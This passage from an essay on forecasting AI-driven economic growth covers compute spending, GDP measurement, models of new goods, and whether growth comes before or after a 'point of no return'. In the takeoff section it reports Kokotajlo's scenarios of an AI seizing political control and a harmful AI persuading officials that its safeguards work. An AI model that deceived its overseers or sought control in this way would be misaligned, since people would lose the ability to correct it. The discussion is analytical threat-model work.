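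The same question about labour and compute arises in METR's study of Anthropic, which attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute that the company had reason to buy as its researchers became more productive. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which makes σ equal to 1. Under this formula, progress 1.9 times as fast requires 3.2 times as much research labour if compute stays fixed, but only 1.9 times as much of each if compute grows in step with labour.

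Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. In Tadepalli's formula, this would make progress nearly four times as fast, even with no additional compute. Measured progress was only about twice as fast, perhaps because people overestimate how much AI helps them, because waiting for experiments slows them down, or because the newest tools arrived too recently to affect a yearly average. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but experiments might not become a bottleneck until research labour is far more abundant.

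### How long can spending keep growing?

Effective compute has grown partly because companies spend more on it each year, and they can't spend more than the world produces. If spending on compute starts at 1% of world output and that share doubles each year, it reaches 100% after ln 100 / ln 2 ≈ 6.6 years. The practical limit would come earlier, because people also need food, housing and other goods. If compute could take at most 20% of output, the doubling would stop after 4.3 years.

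Current spending is not far below 1% of world output. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta told investors they planned to spend a combined total of roughly $650 billion that year, much of it on AI data centres. That is about 0.5% of world output, which is around $120 trillion. If spending doubled every year from there, it would reach 20% of output in a little over five years and all of it in seven and a half.

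Effective compute would keep growing after spending reached its limit, but more slowly. If each year spending doubles, hardware improves by 32% and algorithms improve sixfold, the effective compute that companies buy rises about 16-fold. Without growth in spending, it rises about eightfold. The slowdown would be larger if algorithmic progress depends on increasing compute for experiments.

Economic growth becomes important again once compute takes the largest share of output that people will allow, because spending on it can then grow only as fast as output does. The budget would take about 23 years to double with growth of 3% a year, and less than three with growth of 30%. Forecasters can mostly ignore GDP if they expect effective compute to reach the necessary level within a few years, but not if they expect it to take decades.

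### A short record or a long one

Detailed data on compute and algorithms cover little more than a decade, and the trends can change quickly. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028 and predicted that models would then be able to complete tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with a 95% range from less than 3 weeks to 30 weeks. If the best models in general have since improved 1.9 times as fast as before, as Anthropic's have, they will reach that level in mid-2027.

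Extrapolating the acceleration is even riskier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the speed-up at Anthropic compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Hyperbolic growth models use the same reasoning, with each gain making the next one faster. But comparing one year with the years before it can show only that progress sped up, not how its speed will change next.

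Because effective compute grows rapidly, even large uncertainty about how much human-level AI requires changes the forecast date relatively little. Davidson discusses requirements from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, a ten-million-fold range. If effective compute grows eightfold a year, it crosses that range in less than eight years. By comparison, Roodman's median explosion dates span 32 years when the same equation is fitted to four versions of the GWP data.

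Forecasters who use compute can also say what kind of change to expect, but only because choosing compute means assuming that the change will come from AI. Their forecasts would miss a transformation caused by something else. Past trends in compute also don't show how much of it would be enough to transform the economy. The GWP record includes two such transformations, but computers played no part in either.

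## Can technology leap ahead while measured GDP does not?

By one estimate, AI algorithms become six times as efficient every year, while world output grows by about 3%. One reason for the gap is that AI is still a small part of what people buy. Another is that statisticians often give a product less weight in real GDP as it becomes cheap and plentiful.

### Adding apples to oranges

To add up different goods, statisticians weight quantities by prices, but prices change from year to year. *Estimating Methods*, a handbook from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, shows the problem with an example about fruit.

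| | Year 1 price | Year 1 quantity | Year 2 price | Year 2 quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | $0.20 | 10 | $0.25 | 20 |
| Oranges | $0.10 | 30 | $0.20 | 20 |

At year 1 prices, the fruit was worth $5.00 in year 1 and $6.00 in year 2, so output grew by 20%. At year 2 prices it was worth $8.50 and then $9.00, so output grew by only 5.9%. BEA multiplies the two growth factors and takes the square root. With p for prices and q for quantities, the formula is

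growth factor = √( (Σp₁q₂ / Σp₁q₁) × (Σp₂q₂ / Σp₂q₁) )

For the fruit, this is √(1.200 × 1.059), or 1.127, so real growth is 12.7%. BEA does the same for every pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results together, like links in a chain. When prices and quantities change only a little each year, the formula is close to a simpler one:

real growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

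If bread takes 20% of spending, 1% more bread adds 0.2% to real GDP.

Until 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) calculated that the US economy grew by 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Computers were extremely expensive in 1970, so at 1970 prices a modest rise in computing power looked like an enormous gain. Chain-weighting removes this problem because it uses only the prices of the two years it compares.

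### Why cheap goods lose weight

A good's share of spending falls if its price drops by a larger factor than purchases of it grow. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, imagines an economy that produces three units each of apples and brass, all at $1 a unit. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy five times as much of it. Spending on brass falls from $3 to $1.50, and its share of total spending falls from a half to a third.

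This breakthrough doubles real GDP under BEA's formula. Suppose five more breakthroughs follow, each with the same effect on the price and quantity of brass, while apples stay the same. By the time the sixth arrives, brass accounts for only 3% of spending, so that breakthrough raises real GDP by just 6.5%, even though it also increases brass production fivefold.

Wentworth applies this to an argument he sometimes hears, that AI should arrive smoothly because real GDP has grown smoothly through many technological upheavals. He replies that GDP looks smooth because statisticians keep shifting weight to the goods and services that technology has changed least. US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, though people now carry devices that no amount of money could have bought then. A sudden jump in AI might likewise barely show up in real GDP, because much of GDP would soon consist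 of things that AI hadn't made cheaper.

The argument is strongest for products that take a small share of spending. Wentworth mostly describes GDP at fixed recent prices, which gives a product that is cheap today little weight in earlier years too. Chain-weighting, which most rich countries now use, gives a product its full weight while people still spend heavily on it, so the first brass breakthrough would show clearly in measured GDP. Wentworth acknowledges that rapid progress in one sector can raise chain-weighted growth for a few years before the sector's weight shrinks.

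Whether the shrinking weight is a flaw depends on what one wants to know. Commenters on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* argued that it is correct, because the billionth transistor is worth much less to people than the first. They also pointed out that, over short periods, real GDP growth shows how much better off people have become. Wentworth agreed but replied that someone trying to predict technology isn't asking what it is worth to consumers.

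One commenter described a pill that adds thirty healthy years to a person's life. If it starts out expensive and slowly gets cheaper, people spend heavily on it and GDP rises. If it costs almost nothing from the start, it adds little to GDP and puts much of the healthcare industry out of business, so measured output might fall.

### A new good that slows growth

In Trammell (2025), *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, the economist Philip Trammell gives an example in which GDP growth slows even though machines can do everything. At first there is only one good. Later people can also buy a second, and their well-being, which economists call utility, is

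U = ln(x₁) + x₂

where x₁ is the quantity of the old good and x₂ the quantity of the new one. An extra unit of the new good always adds 1 to utility. An extra unit of the old good adds 1/x₁, so it is worth less the more of it people already have.

Production of the old good grows by 2% a year until it reaches one unit per person. In that year, which Trammell calls year 0, a technological advance automates all production and makes the new good possible. The two goods cost the same to make, and productivity in both starts to grow by 30% a year. More of the old good would now be worth less to people than the new good, so all additional output is the new good. After 14 years of continuous growth at 30%, total output is 67 units, of which 66 are the new good.

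From then on, productivity in the old good grows by 100% a year, while productivity in the new good stays where it is. Whenever the price of the old good halves, people buy twice as much of it, and an extra unit is then worth half as much to them. They therefore keep spending 1/67 of their budget on it, and GDP growth is

(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) = 1.5% a year

| Period | Old good | New good | GDP growth a year | GDP growth if nobody had invented the new good |
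|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | Grows by 2% a year | None | 2% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | 1 unit | Rises to 66 units | 30% | 30% |
| After year 14 | Grows by 100% a year | 66 units | 1.5% | 100% |

The new good makes everyone much better off and lowers GDP growth from 100% to 1.5%. With this utility function, the old good would always add a sixty-seventh of its own growth rate to GDP growth, so GDP could still accelerate if growth in the old good did. But if there is a limit to how much utility people can get from the old good, GDP growth falls to zero even if production of the old good grows without bound.

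The result depends on the assumption that productivity in making the new good stops improving after year 14. That assumption is odd for an economy in which machines do all the research. Trammell later suggested two reasons why new goods might improve slowly. Researchers have to divide their time among more products, and manufacturers learn by making things, so they learn slowly while a product is too expensive to sell in large numbers.

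### When every good eventually becomes free

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, August 2026) presents a model in which productivity in every good, including new ones, reaches infinity at a finite date, yet GDP grows at a constant rate forever.

The model has an endless series of goods, each of which becomes free on its own date. A good that will become free in time i costs i per unit. The utility from x units of any one good is 1 − e^(−x), which approaches 1 as x grows but never exceeds it.

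People take unlimited amounts of the goods that are already free and spend their money on the rest. They get the most from their budget when the last dollar spent on each good adds the same utility, so e^(−x)/i must be equal for all the goods they buy. With the budget Trammell chose, they buy only goods that will be free within one unit of time, and they buy −ln(i) units of each.

The quantity of each good grows at a rate of 1/(−i·ln(i)), and its weight in spending is −4i·ln(i). Multiplying the two gives 4 for every good, so GDP always grows by 400% per unit of time. The length of that unit is arbitrary. If it is 200 years, GDP grows by 2% a year, and the table shows four of the goods on sale at any moment.

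| Years until free | Units bought per person | Spending, compared with the average good | Growth in quantity a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 10.9% |

In each row, the last two columns multiply to 2%. When a good is two years from becoming free, its production grows very quickly, but people have nearly all they want of it and spend little on it. Its weight in GDP falls to zero by the time its growth becomes infinite.

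Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so production of that book is in effect already infinite. Readers instead spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

He chose the formulas so that growth would be exactly constant, and other choices would make it rise or fall. But he tentatively thinks something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since birth rates fell. Before then, most growth came from population, so real GDP was close to a count of identical bundles of food and clothing. Since then, people have kept moving their spending to new kinds of goods, so he doubts the old acceleration would have to return even if machines restored the feedback from output to growth.

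### Steady growth from a steady flow of new goods

Most theories of steady growth require something, such as the quantity or quality of goods, to grow exponentially. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) shows that measured GDP can grow by a constant percentage without any such exponential growth. In this theory, that happens when new goods keep arriving at a constant rate, each good becomes cheaper relative to newer goods as it ages, and people spend only a limited amount on very old goods.

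Suppose a new product appears every year and stays on sale for 35 years. People spend the same amount on it each year, while its price halves relative to their incomes over the 35 years. Prices of existing products then fall by an average of ln 2 / 35, or about 2% a year, while total spending stays the same, so statisticians would record real growth of about 2% a year forever. Yet there are always 35 products on sale, and production of each only doubles before it disappears.

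This bears on whether growth must slow if ideas get harder to find. In Jones's theory, income can't keep growing exponentially unless the number of researchers also grows. In Horii's, a constant population of researchers can produce steady measured growth as long as they keep inventing new products, even if past discoveries don't make later ones any easier. We can't easily tell from GDP alone which theory is right, because both can produce steady exponential growth over the past two centuries. *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* makes the same calculation and leaves open how much of the past century's growth the mechanism explains.

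If there is a limit to what people can get from existing goods, no amount of money makes up for missing the new ones. Horii asks whether a reader would go back two hundred years, without modern medicine or most modern products, in exchange for an arbitrarily large income. For anyone who would refuse, the improvement since then is infinite in money terms, and measured GDP captures only part of it. Horii therefore doesn't conclude that official figures exaggerate growth.

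### What better statistics could fix

Some of the gap between technology and GDP is ordinary measurement error. If a lamp gives more light for the same price, statisticians should count this as a fall in the price of light, but for a long time they didn't. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) found that traditional price indexes had understated the growth in lighting output since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or nearly four percentage points a year. But lighting is a small part of the economy. If it made up 1% of spending, correcting the error would add only about 0.04 percentage points to annual GDP growth.

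Statisticians now adjust many prices for quality, including those of computers, but free products are still a problem. If people stop paying for text messages and use WhatsApp instead, GDP falls. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) propose a companion to GDP that includes the benefits of new and free goods. They asked a representative sample of US internet users to choose between keeping Facebook and being paid to give it up for a time. The choices could have real consequences, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

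One study found that counting Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in welfare from 2004 to 2017. Counting improvements in smartphones would have added about 0.63 points, though that figure is less certain because it comes from a laboratory study of phone cameras in the Netherlands. Advertising revenue can't replace surveys of what a free service is worth to its users, because advertisers pay for the number of people who see a page, regardless of how much those people value it.

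Collis and Brynjolfsson have also applied the method to generative AI. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) reports their finding that 82 million American users would have to be paid an average of $98 each to give it up for a month. This comes to about $97 billion a year, or 0.33% of US GDP. The figures date from late 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. But even a benefit ten times as large would be about 3% of GDP, roughly one or two years of normal growth.

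Baumol's effect can lower GDP growth as slow-growing sectors come to dominate spending. Better surveys wouldn't change this, because the statistics are correct. Trammell gives the example of an economy where food production grows by 5% a year and the supply of string quartets by 1%. When each takes half of spending, GDP grows by 3%. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a larger share on music, and once that share reaches 90%, GDP grows by 1.4%, although neither industry has slowed. Economists usually discuss this effect in cases where some tasks still need people, such as the weak links in production. Trammell's examples show that it can also arise when machines do everything.

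He considers another problem deeper. Chain-weighted GDP has a consistent meaning only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget among goods in the same proportions whether rich or poor. In reality, a billionaire spends a far smaller share on food than someone who is starving. As a result, measured GDP depends on the path an economy takes, and two economies that start and end with the same goods can have different measured growth.

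Suppose food production grows by 5% a year for a century, leaving people with 131 times as much food. If food is the only good, real GDP also rises 131-fold. Now suppose string quartets also exist during that century and take half of spending. GDP then grows by 3% a year and rises 19-fold. If the quartets then disappear, measured GDP falls further. People have as much food as in the food-only economy, but real GDP is less than a sixth as large.

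Trammell argues that better data collection can't solve this, because there is no true quantity for statisticians to measure. GDP still works well for many purposes. People usually live better in countries with higher GDP, in booms than in recessions, and, in most countries, as GDP grows over the long run. But these comparisons don't show that a future with faster GDP growth is better, or more technologically advanced, than one with slower growth.

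He illustrates this with a list of possible goods whose production grows by 5%, 2.5%, 1.67% a year and so on. If a society invents only the first good, its GDP grows by 5% a year. A society that invents the first ten has long-run growth of only 0.5%, but it is better off because it has everything the first society has and nine more goods.

### Does automation have anything to do with it?

Jess Riedel, replying to Trammell's 2025 post, argued that the result comes from the utility function, not from automation. In his version of the example, people can make the new good from the beginning, but they don't want any until they have enough of the old one. They then gradually shift their spending to the new good. GDP growth slows from the old good's rate to the new good's rate, without any automation or sudden change in productivity. Riedel therefore considers the result to be Baumol's effect.

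If he is right, the past is a fairly good guide. People's tastes may slow growth at some point, but there is no special reason to expect this just when AI raises productivity. Riedel also thinks that some people will always want things with no natural limit, such as enormous computers or travel to other galaxies. As long as they don't devote nearly all their effort to goals with a limit, he expects advanced AI to produce rapid GDP growth.

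Trammell agreed that the effect is basically Baumol's, and changed his title to make clear that new goods are essential to it. But he thinks the timing may not be a coincidence. Technology that automates everything could also lead to products nobody would otherwise have invented, so productivity and tastes could change together. At 30% growth, the economy would soon be hundreds of times larger, and nobody knows what people that rich would want to buy.

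Riedel found it hard to think of a product that would be impossible without full automation. One can reasonably doubt that the effect would occur often, but Trammell needed only one consistent example to show that full automation doesn't guarantee fast GDP growth. He said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation. New goods could also increase growth if their production expanded faster than average.

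### Even odds on a tenfold rise

Trammell still finds the case for very fast growth powerful. In an economy of robots that build robots, growth depends on how quickly the robots can copy themselves. He notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and sees no reason to think biology has reached the limit. Robots could also do in ten years what people would otherwise do in a thousand.

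If machines do everything, he considers growth at about a million to ten million times today's rate a natural central case. But he is enormously uncertain, giving a 50% chance that the peak rate would be between ten times and a trillion times today's and a 25% chance that it would be lower.

He also gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. This might be natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts or the company of other people. Some of these limits would be a matter of choice. Governments could make GDP explode by banning the rental of beaches, which would remove a slow-growing item from the total but leave people worse off.

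Combining the two estimates gives

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

Trammell therefore gives a 50% chance that growth will peak at no more than ten times today's rate. With world growth at about 3%, that would be about 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Trammell offers the figures tentatively and says he is better at generating insights than at weighing them. The figures also don't measure the chance that AI will transform the world, since in some futures with slow GDP growth, machines multiply extremely fast and people keep moving their spending to new things.

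### What to track instead

Valuing today's output at old prices would not help. In 1949 a transistor cost about $1,000, and manufacturers now make nearly 10^21 a year. At the 1949 price, a year's production would be worth 10^24 dollars, about ten billion times the output of the world economy. Wentworth thinks old prices give some idea of how strange the present would look to people from the past. Trammell disagrees, arguing that if caviar became cheap to make and someone built a car that ran on it, such an index could rise enormously without the world looking very different.

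Riedel considered the opposite approach, asking how many times over people could afford everything they buy today. The slowest-improving good then determines the answer, so Baumol's effect applies again. He concluded that anyone interested in a particular change, such as energy use or the number of planets people have settled, should measure it directly. Trammell also doubts that any single number can replace GDP.

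| Measure | What it would track | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | How fast the things people spend money on are changing | Better new goods can lower it |
| Output at old prices | How strange the present would look to people from the past | One very cheap product can dominate it |
| Cost of today's goods | How easily people could afford their present way of life | The slowest-improving good dominates it |
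| Energy use | How fast people use up physical resources | It misses gains in efficiency |
| Welfare from the value of a statistical life | How well off people are, including their health and new goods | Small changes in interest rates can reverse the result |
| Share of income that goes to owners of capital | How far machines have replaced workers | It doesn't show how much people produce |

The welfare measure comes from *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026). It starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from the extra pay people demand for dangerous work. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000, the value is $10 million. People demand more when the rest of their life is worth more to them, and when an extra dollar is worth less to them. The value therefore equals the utility of the rest of a person's life divided by the utility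 of an extra dollar.

Interest rates make it possible to separate the two. If savers can earn 5% interest and discount the future by only 1% a year, they will keep saving until an extra dollar next year is worth about 4% less to them than a dollar now. This gives

growth in lifetime utility = growth in the value of a statistical life + discount rate − interest rate

Trammell and Jones's slides from March 2026 put the growth of American lifetime utility from 1940 to 2024 at 6.0% + 1% − 4.7%, or 2.3% a year. That is nearly a sevenfold rise, whereas a standard calculation from consumption gives about a doubling. Their later paper puts the rise at more than fivefold. But if the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. The slides also show utility falling by 0.5% a year since 1980, a period that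 includes the arrival of the internet and large gains in life expectancy. This fall probably reflects errors in the inputs more than a real decline, so the method isn't yet precise enough to show whether AI is making people better off.

Trammell suggests that governments could pass laws in advance that take effect only when the economy reaches some threshold, such as a basic income that begins to grow once capital's share of income passes 80%. A threshold based on GDP growth could fail badly. In his two-good economy, a law that applied only while GDP growth was at least 30% would lapse after fourteen years, just as production of the old good began to grow by 100% a year.

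## Does growth speed up before or after the changes that matter?

A law that takes effect once GDP growth passes a threshold is useful only if growth speeds up early enough. The same is true of a plan to start preparing for advanced AI once its effects appear in the growth figures. Some widely used definitions of an AI transition also depend on growth, so they could give the wrong date for it if growth lags behind other large changes.

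### Defining a transition by its growth rate

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* quotes her as adding that the world economy would then more than double within four years of the software's arrival. The world economy grows about 3% a year, so ten times as fast is about 30%. Four years at that rate would multiply output by 2.9, so output could still more than double in that time if growth took a while to reach 30%.

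The same post applies her definition to Roodman's hyperbolic model. On the median path, world output doubles between about 2037 and 2040, which would put transformative AI in about 2037. The post advises against forecasting this way, partly because the model's predicted date for the explosion has kept moving later in recent decades.

Cotra's proviso about use matters because AI could meet her definition while the world economy kept growing at 3% a year, for example if governments restricted the software or companies were slow to adopt it.

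Paul Christiano, who defended the smooth view of economic history against Garfinkel, uses growth to describe how gradual the transition will be. He expects a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period, growing by an average of 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. If growth were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in successive years and then reached 100%, the takeoff would be slow, because output would have risen 2.4-fold in the first four years. If growth jumped straight from 3% to 100%, the takeoff would be fast. Davidson instead defines takeoff by which tasks AI can do, whatever happens to output.

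Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because technology usually improves in small steps. Before anyone builds an AI system that can transform the economy in a year, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that transforms it over several years.

### Two effects of the same cause

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that growth is a poor guide to the date that matters most for people who want to make AI less dangerous. That date is the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to affect the outcome. He expects this loss to be gradual and thinks the point of no return could easily come years before growth speeds up.

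New AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two could require different capabilities and follow them after different delays. Suppose AI that can do most jobs arrives in 2030, but companies take five years to adopt it widely enough to raise world growth. Suppose also that AI able to seize political control arrives in 2032 and does so within a year. The point of no return then comes in 2033 and faster growth in 2035, even though the capabilities needed for growth arrived first.

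Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect the economic delay to be longer. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction could afford to use it as a strategist. Raising world output also requires designing products, testing them, building factories and competing with established firms. Hernán Cortés took about two years to conquer Mexico, and many new products take longer than that to win a market.

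An AI system with harmful goals might only have to neutralise the people trying to stop it, rather than conquer anything. It could, for instance, persuade officials that its safeguards work. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI for themselves, which would hold back growth without making the AI any less dangerous. Destruction may also be easier than growth. Kokotajlo says dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth.

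These scenarios show that the order is uncertain, but not that a point of no return is likely to come first. In other scenarios growth could speed up first, for example if AI is good at running factories and poor at politics. The capabilities needed for each may also be closely related, since planning, persuasion and engineering are useful in both business and war. Kokotajlo says his arguments are inconclusive and that growth could speed up years before the point of no return. His main claim is that anyone who expects the two to coincide has to explain why both the capabilities and the delays would match.

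People who expect equally dramatic progress in AI can disagree widely about GDP growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns several such views into growth scenarios. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of AI, mainly expects that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". If Yudkowsky is right, people won't be able to see the catastrophe coming from growth figures.

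### Did conquest come before growth?

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans from forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. In his reading of Roodman's graph, world output was still on its old trend in 1700, and its growth clearly sped up only around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 people outside Europe could no longer do much to prevent European dominance, although in 1000 CE nobody could have predicted which part of the world, if any, would dominate the rest.

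A commenter on the essay replied that growth was already unusual by 1700, especially in the leading countries, and gave these population figures.

| | Growth a year, 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. Had the world's population grown at that rate from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, it would have risen more than 4,000-fold, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. British growth then almost tripled. The commenter compared this to a future in which US output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven. By the end of the second doubling, observers would agree that something fundamental had changed, and many strange things would already have happened, but growth would have been visibly speeding up all along.

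Kokotajlo accepted that growth in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world growth, and that the precedent supports him less than he had thought. He maintained that the point of no return had already passed by 1700, about when an observer could first have been confident that growth was speeding up.

The table partly supports him. Spain led the early conquests, yet its population grew only slightly faster between 1500 and 1700 than it had before. In England, productivity growth began around 1600 by the best recent estimates, decades after the Spanish had conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Conquest also caused some of the later acceleration by bringing American crops to Europe and China. So people in 1650 could have inferred from growth in a leading country that Europe was changing, but the Aztecs had no such evidence in 1519.

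A catastrophe can also be hard to see in total world output. In the sixteenth century, epidemics and conquest killed a large part of the population of the Americas, but estimates of world output still rise by about 0.3% a year because output grew elsewhere.

This is only one case, and not a very close analogy to AI. European empires took centuries to build, and people ran them. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying on this case, since other analogies might fit AI better.

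### The case for a number anyone can check

Kokotajlo's preferred definition is harder to apply. He calls a takeoff slower the more the period before the point of no return meets five conditions: small AI failures give people a chance to learn, AI systems are diverse, people are alarmed about the risks, many groups have advanced AI, and the world has already become strange. He admits that these conditions have no precise test, but thinks it is better to try to make a relevant definition precise than to start with a precise but irrelevant one.

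His two examples show how the definitions can disagree. In the first, companies develop very profitable AI, the public is alarmed and many groups compete, but new products take years to spread. Dangerous AI takes control in the meantime, and world growth later jumps from 3% to 300% a year. This takeoff is slow by his definition and fast by Christiano's. In the second, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and works with a leading company to build one human-level system, which costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Soon nobody can effectively oppose the system, but it's too expensive to change the economy quickly. Output therefore doubles in four years before it doubles in one, which makes the takeoff slow by Christiano's definition, though it is fast by his own.

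Growth is still worth keeping as a measure. People can bet on GDP and settle the bet from published statistics, whereas they could argue indefinitely about whether the world has become strange. To forecast growth, they also have to say how AI will spread, who will buy its products and which tasks will remain scarce. And growth combines the effects of AI in thousands of industries, including ones that nobody thought to examine.

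The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* argues that very capable AI tools could exist for years without making everyone rich if governments prevent AI from changing housing or medicine. Those tools could still help researchers make AI safer, so people who waited for growth would miss the period when AI was strong enough to help but had not yet transformed the economy. The post asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists, a more useful question than whether GDP showed it.

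### Why productivity can fall first

Even where nothing blocks a new technology, measured productivity may dip before it rises. Suppose a company produces $100 million of goods a year, and one year a tenth of its staff stop making goods and redesign its work around AI. The company then produces $90 million of goods with the same number of workers, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. It has also produced a better way of working, but statisticians usually don't count that as output.

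If the redesign works and the staff return to their old jobs, the company might produce $108 million. Measured productivity then rises by 20% from its low point, although the company is only 8% more productive than before the redesign. The figures first understate the improvement and then overstate its speed. Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, because a graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point.

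The dip occurs only if spending on such unmeasured assets grows quickly. If the company put a tenth of its staff on redesign every year, its measured output would always be too low, but its measured growth rate would be about right. A J-curve is also hard to distinguish from failure while it is happening, because productivity falls in the same way when a company reorganises around a technology that turns out to be useless.

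Spending on data centres has the opposite effect, because statisticians count buildings and chips as investment as soon as companies buy them. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft rose from 1.33% of US GDP in 2025 to 2.3% in the first nine months of 2026. A rise of that size can add up to about a percentage point to measured output before AI has made anyone more productive. The actual contribution is smaller because the companies import many of the chips and build some data centres abroad. Faster growth for a year or two could therefore reflect only companies' expectations of AI.

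### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that would appear before growth became extreme. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software. If information capital can easily replace labour, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, it takes over more and more of production. Growth then keeps speeding up, because the economy can also produce more information capital. In the model, with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Nordhaus sets the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20% a year.

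The model implies several trends that economists could look for in US data. There is also a check for productivity gains that official statistics might have missed.

| Sign of a coming singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
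| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Industries outside computing show hidden gains | No |

He concluded that the singularity was "not near" and repeated this in the version published in 2021. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. Extending the recent trend in a straight line put that at about 2100, give or take 20 years. Extending the trend in information capital's share gave a wait of more than a century.

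Extrapolating a straight line is a questionable way to date an accelerating process. In this kind of model, when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. Going from a 40% capital share of income to an 80% share raises that ratio sixfold, so effective capital per worker has to grow by a factor of 6^5, or 7,776. That takes 94 years if effective capital per worker grows 10% a year, but 13 years if it doubles annually. The tests can show that a transition hasn't begun, but the dates depend on information capital continuing to improve at its past rate.

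Nordhaus also wrote that the point at which owners of capital receive nearly all income was far off and would "flash warning signals", giving people time to decide how to organise such a society. People would get that warning if AI changes the world mainly by taking over paid work, but they might not if a few systems can take political or military control first. He discussed weapons that choose their own targets, and noted that employees' pay had slightly increased as a share of US defence output, so machines weren't yet replacing soldiers on a large scale. But that figure measures how many people an army employs, and would be little help in judging who controls it.

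### The signs in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates these tests monthly. The lab launched the project in June as the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker. It kept three of Nordhaus's tests, covering productivity, capital's share of income and information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution and hidden productivity gains because economists can't measure them reliably every month. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because machines that became much more productive would eventually lower the ratio instead of raising it.

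The lab fits a trend to each of its 12 indicators, using data up to 2019 and usually starting in 1997. It then simulates what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010 and only ordinary fluctuations had continued. An indicator counts as strong evidence for a transformation if its recent average is higher than 95% of these simulations, and as mild evidence if it is higher than 80% but not 95%. An indicator in the lowest fifth counts as evidence against a transformation. The table gives the reading for 1 July 2026.

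| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
| None | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; energy use; capital's share of the supply chain for electronics; the highest such share in any industry |

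The two supply-chain measures test for an economy of robots that build robots. They trace a dollar spent on a product back through all the suppliers and calculate how much goes to owners of capital instead of workers. If machines made electronics without human labour at any stage, capital's share would be 100%. The actual share for electronics is flat or slightly falling.

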